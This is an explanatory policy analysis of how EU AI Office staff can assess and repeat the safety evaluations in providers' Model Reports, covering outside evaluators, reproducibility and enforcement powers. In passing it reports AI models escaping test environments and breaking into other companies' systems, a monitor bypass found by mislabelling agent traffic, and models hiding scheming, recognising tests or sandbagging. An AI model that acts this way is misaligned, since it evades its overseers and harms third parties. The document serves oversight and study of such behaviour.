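Public benchmarks only partly test a model's safeguards. AI Luminate, from the industry group MLCommons, tests whether models resist prompts designed to elicit dangerous or illegal behaviour. Vanschoren notes that many models have failure rates above 10 percent. A high failure rate shows a problem with the safeguards, but a model with a low rate could still fail against an attacker who keeps changing the prompt.

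Staff also can't easily tell whether one provider's safeguards are stronger than another's. According to GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards are effective or how they compare across models. If one company's testers found a jailbreak after 50 hours and another's found none after 10, the second company's safeguards might look stronger only because its testers spent less time on them.

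Providers must describe limitations, and the Code gives the example of training a model on examples of bad behaviour, which may make later instances of that behaviour harder to identify. A fall in detected problems could then mean that the model behaves better or that its bad behaviour has become harder to detect. A provider that reports such a fall should also explain how it determined which had happened.

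Measure 5.1 also requires providers to take into account how people get the model. A provider that offers the model only through its own service can improve a filter after someone finds a way past it. But if people can download the model, they can run it without the filter and retrain it to stop refusing requests. A Model Report for a downloadable model would therefore need results from tests in which skilled attackers had the model's parameters and enough computing power to retrain it.

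## Who ran the tests, and what do outside evaluators add?

How far AI Office staff can trust a test also depends on who ran it. A provider's employees work for a company that wants to release the model, while an outside evaluator usually has less to gain from a reassuring score. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* therefore requires the Model Report to cover the testers as well as the tests. It must include:

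- the access and other resources that the provider gave its own evaluation teams and any independent external evaluators (Measure 7.3(1)(g));
- any available reports from those evaluators, and from outside reviewers of the provider's security (Measure 7.4(1));
- the reasons for choosing an evaluator or, if none took part, the reasons why the Code allowed that (Measure 7.4(2) and (3));
- whether and how the evaluators' input informed the decision to release the model (Measure 7.2(3)).

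If a provider delays its full report, the AI Office may not receive the outside evaluators' reports until after the model is released, because the interim report doesn't have to include them.

### What testers should have

Appendix 3.4 requires evaluation teams to combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. It counts a PhD or equivalent experience, having designed a recognised evaluation method, and three years of work in a relevant field as signs of this expertise. But the reporting requirement in Measure 7.3(1)(g) covers only the teams' access and resources. A provider has to explain why its outside evaluator was qualified, but it could leave out its own team's qualifications, such as whether anyone testing the model's hacking ability had worked in network security.

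The appendix is more specific about resources. The last column shows what a provider might write about the invented hacking test.

| Resource | What Appendix 3.4 requires | Example of a useful entry |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | The versions with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, chains of thought and internal data such as activations (the numbers a model computes on its way to an answer) | Helpful-only version and full reasoning, but no activations |
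| Information | Where appropriate, the system prompt, relevant training data, test sets and earlier results | System prompt and last year's results |
| Time | Enough to design, debug, run and analyse the tests | 12 business days, 3 of them lost to server faults |
| Computing | Enough for long runs, parallel runs and re-runs | 50 million tokens per attempt, five attempts per task |
| People | Adequate staff, plus engineering support to find bugs and refusals | Four testers and one engineer |

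The Code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of adequate time for most risks and methods. A provider can allow less, but staff would have good reason to ask why. Measure 7.3(1)(g) doesn't mention time, but Appendix 3.5 refers to "access, information, time, and other resources", which suggests that the report has to describe how much time testers had. A provider that left out figures like those in the table could simply write that its testers had "adequate access and resources", and staff would have to ask what that meant.

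Appendix 3.5 entitles outside evaluators to the same kinds of resources, although people who could access unreleased model parameters may first have to pass a background check. The provider may rely on the evaluator's word that the evaluator's staffing is adequate. The provider must not store or analyse the evaluator's inputs and outputs without express permission, which helps keep private test questions confidential.

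The provider can also arrange for the evaluators to describe their access and resources directly to the AI Office when the Model Report is submitted. An evaluator that had three days with the model is more likely to say so plainly than the company that set the deadline. But the provider decides whether to make this arrangement, and the Code has no equivalent for the evaluators' findings.

### How an outside test can make up for a thin report

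Suppose a provider reports that its model broke into 60 percent of 40 practice servers and doesn't mention refusals. An outside evaluator runs the helpful-only version on the same servers, and it breaks into 30 of them, or 75 percent, which is the threshold for the provider's next cyber tier. AI Office staff now know that the provider's score probably understates the model's ability and that refusals are a likely reason, even though the provider has added nothing to its report.

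Now suppose the evaluator had only the release version and three days, and the model breaks into 23 servers, or 57.5 percent. This score agrees with the provider's, but it may not be independent confirmation, because the same refusals may have lowered both. Staff can judge how strongly the agreement supports the provider's result only if they know what access the evaluator had.

Outside evaluators can also find problems that a provider doesn't know about and so can't report. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how a METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic in March 2026 attacking some of the systems that monitor the company's internal AI agents. METR found that changing one setting made the software mislabel an agent's traffic, which then bypassed monitoring. Someone without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure probably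 wouldn't have spotted this.

A second case shows how restricted access can weaken an outside investigation. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the models' behaviour, instead of the planned two. But they couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis. Readers of their findings need to know about these limits.

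The Code lets a provider send the AI Office a report from outside evaluators "without implicit endorsement" of its contents, including any criticism of the provider's tests. The provider doesn't have to rebut the criticism, but it must explain whether and how the evaluators' input informed its decision.

### What may not reach the AI Office

A provider has to send outside evaluators' reports only if they are "available", a word the Code doesn't define. If an evaluator hasn't finished its report when the model goes on sale, the provider could submit the Model Report without the evaluator's findings. The AI Office might not receive them until the next regular update, which could be six months later, unless they materially undermined the provider's case for release.

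The Code doesn't expressly require outside evaluators to write a report. AI Office staff could still argue that the provider must report the results, because outside tests under Appendix 3.5 are model evaluations and Measure 7.3(1)(e) covers all relevant results. Staff would then get the scores, but with the provider's description of them instead of the evaluator's.

The required samples of inputs and outputs raise a similar problem. A provider is not allowed to store inputs and outputs from an outside evaluator's tests without the evaluator's permission, so it may have no samples to send to the AI Office. The two parties could avoid this by agreeing before the test that the evaluator will send the samples.

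Providers must also respect "existing" confidentiality obligations and evaluators' control over publication of their findings. These limits can protect an evaluator's private test questions or a government's classified information. But the provider usually helps write the confidentiality agreement, and the Code doesn't expressly require that agreement to let the evaluator share its full findings with the AI Office. Allowing this would do the provider little harm, since Article 78 of the Act already protects trade secrets shared with the AI Office.

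Evaluators who test a model after release have clearer protection than those who test it before. Under Measure 3.5, a provider must not retaliate against post-release evaluators who follow certain rules, and its disclosure procedure normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. Appendix 3.5 sets no such limit for tests before release, when the findings could still affect the decision to release the model.

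### When no outsider has to take part

A provider can release a model without an outside test in two situations. The first is when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The provider must foresee no materially different way for the harm to happen and know of nothing else that would materially increase the risk. The new model must also score no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible or minor differences. The provider must justify these claims in the Model Report.

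A new flagship model usually scores higher than its predecessor, so this exemption is more likely to cover smaller or cheaper models. But outside evaluators may never have tested the reference model. A model that was on the market before the Code was published can serve as a reference without having gone through the Code's assessment, as long as the provider knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable.

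The second exemption is for a provider that can't find a qualified evaluator. The provider must have started looking early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified the evaluators it identified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The Code doesn't say what fee, access or publication rights the provider has to offer, so a search could fail because the terms were poor. Staff who are told that no qualified evaluator could be found should ask to see the call and any replies. Small and medium-sized firms can ask the AI Office for help.

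The reporting rule also leaves a gap when outside evaluators test for only some of the risks. Measure 7.4(2) requires a justification if "no independent external evaluator was involved". A provider that hired a cybersecurity firm but no one to test for biological risks could argue that an evaluator was involved, so no justification is required. The Code is better read as requiring an evaluator or an exemption for each systemic risk, because Appendix 3.5 refers to "the systemic risk" and the first exemption applies one risk at a time.

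### Who counts as qualified and independent

Under Appendix 3.5, an outside evaluator needs significant expertise in the risk, experience evaluating models and suitable information security. It must also agree to protect any commercially confidential information it needs to see. The Glossary defines an independent evaluator as one that does not depend on the provider financially, operationally or for management, and is otherwise free from the provider's control in reaching conclusions.

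Financial dependence is the hardest part to apply, because someone has to pay for the tests. Apollo Research, which has tested several of OpenAI's models, generally asks the companies it works for to pay a fair market price. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo refuses payment that depends on the results, as well as separate grants or investments from companies whose models it evaluates. Employees with a financial interest in a company may not help evaluate it. These rules remove some obvious conflicts, but an evaluator that earned most of its income from one provider might still be reluctant to lose that customer. The Code doesn't specify what share of income would amount to dependence.

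The AI Office is developing a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It presented a proposal at an online workshop on 15 July 2026. On 21 October, it published a report on the discussion. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the qualification criteria cover expertise in the relevant field and the skills needed to evaluate systemic risks, and the independence criteria cover the provider's managerial, financial and operational influence over the evaluator.

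Experts from 19 organisations attended the workshop. The AI Office describes their feedback as positive, though they also raised questions and concerns. They suggested clarifying the scoring system and the criteria for financial and management independence, an area where the Code is also vague. The AI Office calls the report its current view, which may change as the field develops. The scores would apply to evaluators that providers hire. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) for the workshop excluded the Act's scientific panel and the experts the Commission may appoint for its own tests.

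Scoring evaluators would make it easier for AI Office staff to check a provider's explanation for choosing one. At present, a provider could write that it picked a firm for its "recognised expertise", and staff would have to research the firm themselves. But even a top-scoring evaluator can produce a weak test if it gets three days and a heavily restricted model, so staff would need to read the score together with the description of the evaluator's access.

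### Embedded evaluations

Most outside evaluators have tested models remotely, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face incident, because that problem arose much earlier in development. A dangerous model could do damage inside the company long before release, and that risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures as well as the model.

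An evaluator who sees only the final model can also miss problems that were visible earlier in training. In a study that Charnock and colleagues cite, the rate at which OpenAI's o3 mentioned being tested rose from 2 percent to more than 20 percent during one stage of training. A model can also stop showing signs of scheming (covertly pursuing its own goals) by the end of training, because it no longer writes down the relevant reasoning or has learned to phrase it to sound harmless.

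On 27 November 2026, the AI Office invited experts to a workshop in January 2027 on embedded evaluations, in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks:

- what access is appropriate, for example to unreleased models, training data, internal logs and incident records;
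- how long evaluations should last, and how to settle disputes about their scope;
- what evaluators may publish, including any access the provider refused;
- on what grounds, and for how long, a provider may redact or delay a report;
- how a report should indicate what the provider redacted and whether it affects the conclusions.

It also asks how to assess evaluators whose earlier work is confidential, and whether a regulator such as the AI Office should grade them.

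Several groups have already proposed answers. Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at GovAI, set out a detailed design. Two of them, Anderljung and Reuel, were vice-chairs of a group that drafted the Code. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton.

| Question | Charnock and colleagues | AI Evaluator Forum |
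|---|---|---|
| Access | Equal to that of employees doing similar risk assessments or senior alignment researchers; the provider gives reasons for any refusal | Equal to that of highly privileged employees, with exceptions for sensitive data about customers and other third parties |
| Duration | Continuous where feasible | Not specified |
| Publication | Detailed reports at least every three months | Methods, findings, evidence, access and terms |
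| Redaction | A narrow right for the provider; the evaluator states whether redactions matter to the conclusions | Time-limited, and only to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety |
| Serious concerns | To a senior employee, then the board or another oversight body, and eventually a government body if these fail | Prompt, unfiltered contact with the board |

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which focuses on loss of control, proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims and report publicly. This approach would suit a Model Report well. For example, if a provider claimed that its monitors catch nearly all attempts by a model to disable its safeguards, an embedded evaluator could stage such attempts and count how many the monitors missed.

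Providers have reason to be cautious about embedding evaluators in their offices. The evaluators may overhear trade secrets, and a court could order them to hand over their records. Charnock and colleagues suggest company-managed laptops, supervised access and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor. They also acknowledge that evaluators who stay for a long time may become less independent, and propose that the evaluators' colleagues outside the company review their findings. Qualified evaluators are scarce, so embedding them could leave fewer people for tests before release and make it easier for a provider to claim that it couldn't find a qualified evaluator.

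Current arrangements are more limited than the proposals. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November 2026. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one of these agreements. Six evaluators will work inside the company for four months with "scoped rules of access", and they may publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

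The Code doesn't mention embedded evaluations, and a provider can currently satisfy Appendix 3.5 without them. That could change if they become common, because the Code requires state-of-the-art evaluations and "adequate" access for outside evaluators. Hungary has proposed going further by placing EU safety teams inside the companies. Martino Lena considers access necessary but not sufficient, because providers also decide what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them.

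## Could AI Office staff repeat an evaluation?

Outside evaluators can give AI Office staff a second opinion, but the provider chooses them and usually pays them. Staff who doubt a result might prefer to check it themselves, but they couldn't repeat the invented hacking test with only the Model Report. The report would describe the 40 practice servers and the scaffold, but staff wouldn't have the servers or the software, and they might not have access to the version of the model that the provider tested. They would have to ask for these things, and the AI Act lets the Commission demand many of them.

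### What the Code means by reproducibility

Appendix 3.1 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires full evaluations to be reproducible. The Glossary defines this as the ability to get consistent results with the same input data, computational techniques, code and evaluation conditions, so that "other researchers and engineers" can validate, reproduce or improve on them. It then gives examples of how a provider can show that an evaluation is reproducible:

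- independent third parties have successfully reviewed or reproduced it;
- the provider has securely released to the AI Office "adequate amounts" of the test data and code, along with the methods, the test and computing environments, and the elicitation techniques;
- the provider used publicly available tools, technical standards and APIs (interfaces through which software sends requests to a model).

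A provider that released everything listed in the second example would give staff most of what they need to repeat a test. But the release is optional because, as with validity, the examples are only ways in which reproducibility "may be shown". A provider could rely on a peer review instead, even though reviewers can approve a test without running it. Measure 7.3 doesn't require the Model Report to include any of this evidence.

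The definition also doesn't specify how close two results must be to count as consistent, or whether the other researchers and engineers must work outside the provider. If a second team at the provider re-ran the hacking test and got a similar score, that would be useful evidence against a careless mistake, but the AI Office would still be relying on the provider's own account.

The evaluation must still be reproducible. If the provider deleted the practice servers and the scaffold after the test, nobody could reproduce the result under the same conditions. Staff could then argue that the provider had broken its commitment, no matter how thorough its report was.

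### Re-scoring, re-running and rebuilding

Staff could repeat an evaluation in three ways, which need different materials and catch different faults.

| Type of repetition | What staff need | What the Model Report contains | Where staff could get the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-score the provider's transcripts | All transcripts, the reference answers, the marking scheme and any AI grader | At least five random samples, any especially informative trajectories and a description of the scoring | More random samples under Measure 7.3(1)(f); other material under Article 91 of the AI Act |
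| Re-run the provider's test | The tasks, test environment, scaffold, settings and grader, plus the same model version | Descriptions of the tests, scoring and elicitation | A detailed description under Measure 10.1; files under Article 91; the model under Article 92 |
| Build a new test of the same ability | Access to the model, new tasks, and people who understand the risk | Descriptions of the provider's tests and its risk analysis | The model under Article 92; the definition of the risk tier in the provider's Safety and Security Framework |

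Re-scoring takes the least work because staff don't need the model. They would need all 40 transcripts from the hacking test, rather than five samples, to find the eight refusals and recalculate the score without them. The new score would be 75 percent (24 of the 32 tasks the model attempted), which is where the provider's next cyber tier begins.

Liu corrected an agent leaderboard this way, without rerunning any models. But re-scoring can't show what a model would have done with better tools or more time.

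By re-running the provider's test, staff can check whether the reported score was a fluke or the provider misreported it. But they would also repeat any flaw in the test's design, so a matching score would show that the result is reproducible without showing that it is valid. For example, if the servers are unrealistically easy to break into, they will be just as easy the second time, and a model that refuses eight tasks will probably refuse about as many again.

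Staff also have to match the original conditions closely, or they may get a different result even when neither evaluation contains an error. A harder version of the test lowered o3's virology score, and a different scaffold changed GPT-6 Astra's score on the puzzle games. In both cases, someone who knew only the names of the model and the test might have concluded that one of the results was wrong.

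A new test can reveal flaws that a re-run would repeat. If AI Office staff built their own practice servers and the model broke into most of them, the staff would have evidence of its ability that didn't depend on the provider's choices. But a score that differed from the provider's would be harder to interpret, since the new servers might be easier. Staff would have to compare how hard the two sets of tasks are, for instance by having the same professional testers try both.

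### The description that providers must keep

Measure 10.1 requires a provider to keep a "detailed description" of its evaluations, including their results and strategies, and to give it to the AI Office on request. The provider must keep this description for at least ten years after placing the model on the market. It must also keep track of the key decisions in its risk assessment and its justifications for relying on particular methods, but it doesn't have to compile these until asked.

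The provider must draw up the description in advance and keep it up to date, so staff can reasonably expect a quick reply when they ask for it. They can ask without suspecting a breach of the Act. For the hacking test, the description should at least cover how the provider treated refusals and how long the model could work on each server.

But a description may not be enough to recreate the test. Suppose the provider writes that each server ran "an outdated web application with a known vulnerability". A reader would understand the task, but an engineer who built a server from that sentence might choose a different application, which could be much easier to attack. The Code doesn't define "detailed", and Measure 10.1 doesn't mention code, test data or transcripts.

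Non-signatories don't have to follow Measure 10.1, but they still have to keep the technical documentation that the Act itself requires.

### Requests for documents and information

*Article 91* empowers the European Commission to request the documentation that a provider drew up under Articles 53 and 55, or "any additional information that is necessary" to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider first, but doesn't have to.

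It is debatable whether that power covers the files needed to re-run a test. The article doesn't mention code, but Article 92, on testing models, does, so a provider could argue that the Commission has to use Article 92 to obtain code. Staff could reply that Article 92 concerns access to the model, while a scaffold and a set of tasks are information about how the provider carried out its evaluation. Without them, staff may be unable to assess whether the evaluation was reproducible, as the provider promised when it signed the Code.

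A request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and indicate the possible fines. Staff therefore need to know what to ask for. A request for "all information about the cyber evaluation" would leave the provider to decide what that meant. For the hacking test, a more useful request would list:

- copies of the 40 servers, with the reference solution for each;
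- the code for the scaffold and the grader, and the versions of any other software they need;
- every prompt, including the system prompt;
- the exact model version, its text-generation settings and the token limit;
- the transcript and score of every attempt, including any that the provider discarded.

The last item would also help staff discover whether the provider had run the test several times and reported only the most reassuring result.

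Article 91 has other limits. Requests under it go to the provider, so they may not help if an outside evaluator wrote the questions and never shared them with the provider. The article lets the Commission request information, but doesn't expressly let it order a provider to run a new test. If the provider never tried a longer time limit, staff can ask why, but there may be no result to send.

### Testing the model directly

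Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* gives two possible grounds:

- to assess whether the provider complies with the Act, if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient;
- to investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after a qualified alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the Office.

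The AI Office must consult the AI Board before an evaluation on either ground. The article requires consultation, not the Board's consent.

The choice of ground affects how soon staff can begin. To assess compliance, they normally have to request documents first and explain why the provider's response wasn't enough. That could be difficult if the documents are complete and persuasive but staff suspect that the results are wrong, though they might argue that information they can't verify is insufficient. To investigate a systemic risk, they don't have to request documents first, and the words "in particular" suggest that they don't need an alert from the panel either.

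The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how these evaluations work. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. When the Commission requests access to a model, its decision must specify the technical means, components, conditions and deadline. The access may include:

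- an API or internal access;
- the source code and the model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while testers interact with the model.

The Commission may ask for as much access as the provider gives its own employees, or more. But the access must be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation, so staff would need a reason to demand the model's weights if API access were enough.

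Several technical rules would help staff repeat a long agent test. The Commission may set minimum requirements for performance, latency and throughput, which would prevent a provider from offering a connection so slow that 200 long attempts took months. Providers must also remove technical and other constraints that "materially impede an appropriate evaluation", which would include a strict rate limit. The Commission may also require a provider to disable logging of the Commission's tests as far as necessary to protect their integrity and confidentiality. Otherwise the provider could see the AI Office's private questions and, deliberately or not, train its next model on them.

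The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strong enforcement, welcomed these arrangements in its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, because they provide legal certainty and help put the Act into practice.

Staff may not need Article 92 to run a new test. They could presumably use a publicly available model as any customer can, or download it if the provider has published the weights. But the public version of a closed model may refuse dangerous tasks. The provider can also see what its customers ask, and may close accounts that look like hackers' accounts.

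### Who would run the tests

The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations on its behalf. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list, through public procurement or directly from the scientific panel. When it judges an expert's independence, it must consider any shared ownership, management, staff or resources. It must also consider the expert's contracts with the provider concerned, or any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months.

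This could exclude many of the people best able to repeat an evaluation. Apollo Research, for example, signed an agreement with OpenAI in November 2026, and the regulation would require the Commission to weigh that agreement even if it wanted Apollo to test a different company's model. The regulation doesn't automatically disqualify experts with such contracts, and a complete ban might leave the Commission with few experienced testers. A provider can submit reasoned objections to an expert, but the Commission may then end the appointment only if the objection proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert doesn't meet the Act's criteria.

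### The fines behind these powers

Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently:

- infringes the relevant provisions of the Act;
- fails to comply with a request for documents or information, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- fails to carry out a corrective measure that the Commission has requested;
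- fails to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation.

A provider can therefore be fined for withholding its transcripts even if its evaluation was flawless. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) makes this point about information requests in general. The €15 million ceiling matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million, because 3 percent of turnover is higher for the rest. When the Commission sets the fine, it must take into account commitments that the provider made in a code of practice.

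Staff have a reason to make a formal request under Article 91 even for the description that Measure 10.1 already entitles them to. Such a request must warn the provider about fines for incomplete or misleading answers. It is less clear that those fines apply to a vague sentence in a Model Report, which the provider sent because of the Code and not in response to a legal request.

The Commission can request information or test a model without opening formal proceedings. Before imposing a fine, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a response. The provider could use this response to challenge how the AI Office repeated a test. The response can be up to 50 pages long, plus annexes of evidence. The EU's Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

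A fine may therefore come long after a model's release. The Commission normally has five years to impose one, but a request for information or model access restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years. Staff may therefore need to repeat a test on a model the provider has long since replaced. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if it finds an apparent infringement and a risk of serious damage.

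### Private and classified questions

Developers of dangerous-capability tests often keep the questions private, so the provider may have only a score and a general description. If the test belongs to an outside company, AI Office staff would have to negotiate with that company or write their own questions.

Classified questions are even harder to obtain. A US company might be unable to show European officials a test that includes classified information about nuclear weapons. Unlike the Code, Article 91 has no exception for national security laws, but disclosing the questions would still be illegal under US law, even if the company faced a fine. A new test built with European expertise may be the only realistic option.

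The AI Office would also have to protect its own test questions. If the Commission cites a test in its preliminary findings, the provider is entitled to see the documents mentioned in those findings, with confidential information removed. The provider's outside lawyers and technical experts may be able to see unredacted versions under strict conditions. The Commission can withhold documents in exceptional circumstances, but it may still have to choose between keeping a test secret and using it as evidence.

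### Models that no longer exist

Measure 10.1 requires providers to keep the description of an evaluation for ten years, but the Code doesn't expressly require them to keep the model. A provider might evaluate one version, adjust it after release and retire it a year later. Staff who re-ran the hacking test on the current version could get a different score even if the original score was correct.

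Under the Code, Model Reports must describe the versions on the market, and updates to these reports must include a changelog. These records could help staff identify which version they are testing, but staff can't test a version that the provider has deleted. The provider could say that it no longer has the model and so can't give access to it. It is uncertain whether the Commission could treat the deletion as a negligent failure to provide access, especially if the provider deleted the model before receiving a request.

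Downloadable models avoid most of this problem because staff can keep a copy. For closed models, the Commission's best options are to act quickly or ask the provider to preserve the weights. Even then, an old model may need its original software and hardware settings to run as it first did.

### Random variation between runs

A language model's output is usually partly random, so the same model can solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Suppose the model in the hacking test always breaks into 16 of the 40 servers, never breaks into 8, and has a 50 percent chance on each of the remaining 16. On average, it will break into 24. If the provider and the AI Office each run the test once, they will get the same score about 14 percent of the time. About 95 percent of the time, their scores will differ by at most five servers, or 12.5 percentage points.

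For a test with *n* tasks, where *p*ᵢ is the chance of solving task *i*, the standard deviation of the difference between two runs is

√(2 × Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)) / *n*

In this example, the standard deviation of the difference between the two scores is √8 / 40, or about 7 percentage points. If both sides attempt every task five times and average the results, it falls to about 3 points, and 95 percent of differences will be smaller than about 6 points. So if the provider reported 60 percent and the AI Office got 70 percent, the gap could easily be due to chance after one attempt per task, but would be hard to attribute to chance after five.

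New tasks add another source of variation. If the provider and the AI Office each drew a separate set of 40 tasks from the same large pool, and the model could solve 60 percent of the pool, their scores could differ by 21 points by chance. Each side would need about 185 tasks to reduce that range to 10 points. Before repeating a test, staff should therefore decide how large a difference would lead them to question the provider's result, since the Code's word "consistent" doesn't specify one.

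### The cost of repeating long tests

Computing for some agent tests costs less than one might expect. At the prices in the study by AISI and Irregular, five attempts at each of the 40 tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens would cost around $2,000 and certainly less than $12,000. A more expensive model or a longer time limit would increase the cost, and also testing a helpful-only version could double it.

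Skilled labour is likely to cost much more. Engineers have to rebuild the servers, get the scaffold working and inspect failures. They also have to contain the model, because an agent capable enough to be worth testing may attack something outside the test, as happened at AISI in July 2026. With API access, the model stays on the provider's computers, but the AI Office would still need to isolate the practice servers from the internet.

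Studies with human participants are much harder to repeat. Hong and colleagues scheduled almost 24,000 hours of participants' time for their laboratory trial. No regulator could do this for every new model. Staff could instead re-analyse the data from such a trial, or test whether a new model gives better answers to the questions participants asked.

### Access to helpful-only versions

If a provider tested a helpful-only version, staff can't properly re-run the test on the public version. Neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation mentions helpful-only versions. The Commission can still make a good case for access to one, because the regulation covers internal access and everything that employees can use. The Code's definition also generally includes a model's most advanced versions with few or no safeguards.

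The case is harder if no helpful-only version exists. The Code requires a provider to give its testers access to one only "if it exists". If the Commission's experts had the weights, they could try to train away the refusals, but this takes skill and computing power, and might change the model's abilities. The Commission could also argue that refusals are a constraint that materially impedes the evaluation. But it isn't clear that this would oblige a provider to create a new version of its model, since the rule is about removing constraints on access.

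Providers could reasonably object to sharing such a version on security grounds, because criminals and foreign intelligence services would want a copy of a powerful model that will help with almost any attack. The regulation requires appointed experts to maintain appropriate security protocols. Testing on the provider's premises, or through a closely guarded API, would reduce the risk of theft.

### What the AI Office has done so far

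The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler's firm, which represents providers, had found the Office very cooperative before these requests.

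Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that, according to Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, the Commission asked companies how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. It didn't write to every provider, because it was already in close contact with some. Virkkunen didn't name the recipients, but confirmed that they included developers of the most advanced models.

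The questions about outside evaluators could help staff judge how far to trust those evaluators' results. The questions aren't an attempt to repeat a test, at least as Virkkunen described them.

By October, the Commission had also sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, in which their models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls these cases the first test of enforcement. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, the AI Office sent the requests after deciding that the documents the companies had volunteered were not enough.

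The Commission asked both companies for more details in November. As Uuk reports, it wanted to know:

- how many incidents had happened, and where they had affected the EU;
- how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response;
- whether reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor were accurate.

If a model's written reasoning becomes less informative, AI Office staff could reproduce its score exactly and still not know whether the model had recognised the test or deliberately underperformed.

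In early December, the Commission was still assessing the replies, and a spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information". *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January. The companies may have a defence, because the Act exempts research activities and the incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. A dispute about the exemption could determine how far staff can examine tests that a provider runs before a model is ready for sale. It would matter less for the evaluations in a Model Report, because the provider uses those to justify putting the model on the market.

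The AI Office has also begun preparing to test models itself. Mätzler notes that the Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and evaluation, and has opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models. A whistleblower who had worked on an evaluation could tell staff which results were worth repeating. The Office's planned workshop on embedded evaluations may bring in more expertise.

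The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain want the EU to do much more. In an open letter to the European Council, which brings together the leaders of the member states, they called for full enforcement of the Act and the Code. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them. According to Uuk's summary of the letter, the most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations, so the EU should build the capacity to verify claims, including those about computing use and evaluation results. The signatories also want the Commission to follow up its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market.

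As the letter says, the AI Office depends heavily on what providers tell it. But staff could verify a few results, which would take far fewer people than verifying them all. If a provider didn't know which results staff would check, it would have reason to be careful with every one. Staff could start by requesting every transcript from one evaluation whose score was close to a risk tier. They could re-score it without access to the model, consultation with the AI Board or new servers.

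## Who decides how much detail is enough?

If Model Reports described evaluations fully, AI Office staff would have less need to request transcripts or repeat tests. The Code lists the topics a report must cover, but the provider decides how much to write on most of them. Staff can challenge that decision because other provisions set a minimum level of detail and call for interpreting the Code in line with its purpose. If they still disagree, the Commission decides whether to act, and the EU's Court of Justice can review any fine.

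### Where the Code leaves room

The text of the Code, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, leaves the level of detail open in at least seven places:

| Wording or rule | Where it appears | What the provider decides |
|---|---|---|
| "Relevant" results | Measure 7.3(1)(e) | Which results to report |
| "Descriptions" of tests, scoring and elicitation | Measure 7.3(1)(e) | How specific to be |
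| Human baselines "where applicable" | Measure 7.3(1)(e)(v) | Whether to include a baseline |
| Detail proportionate to the risk | Recital (c) | How much detail the risk warrants |
| Less detail for smaller firms | Commitment 7 | How much its limited capacity justifies leaving out |
| References to earlier reports | Commitment 7 | What to repeat and what to cite |
| One report for several models | Commitment 7 | Which models to describe together |

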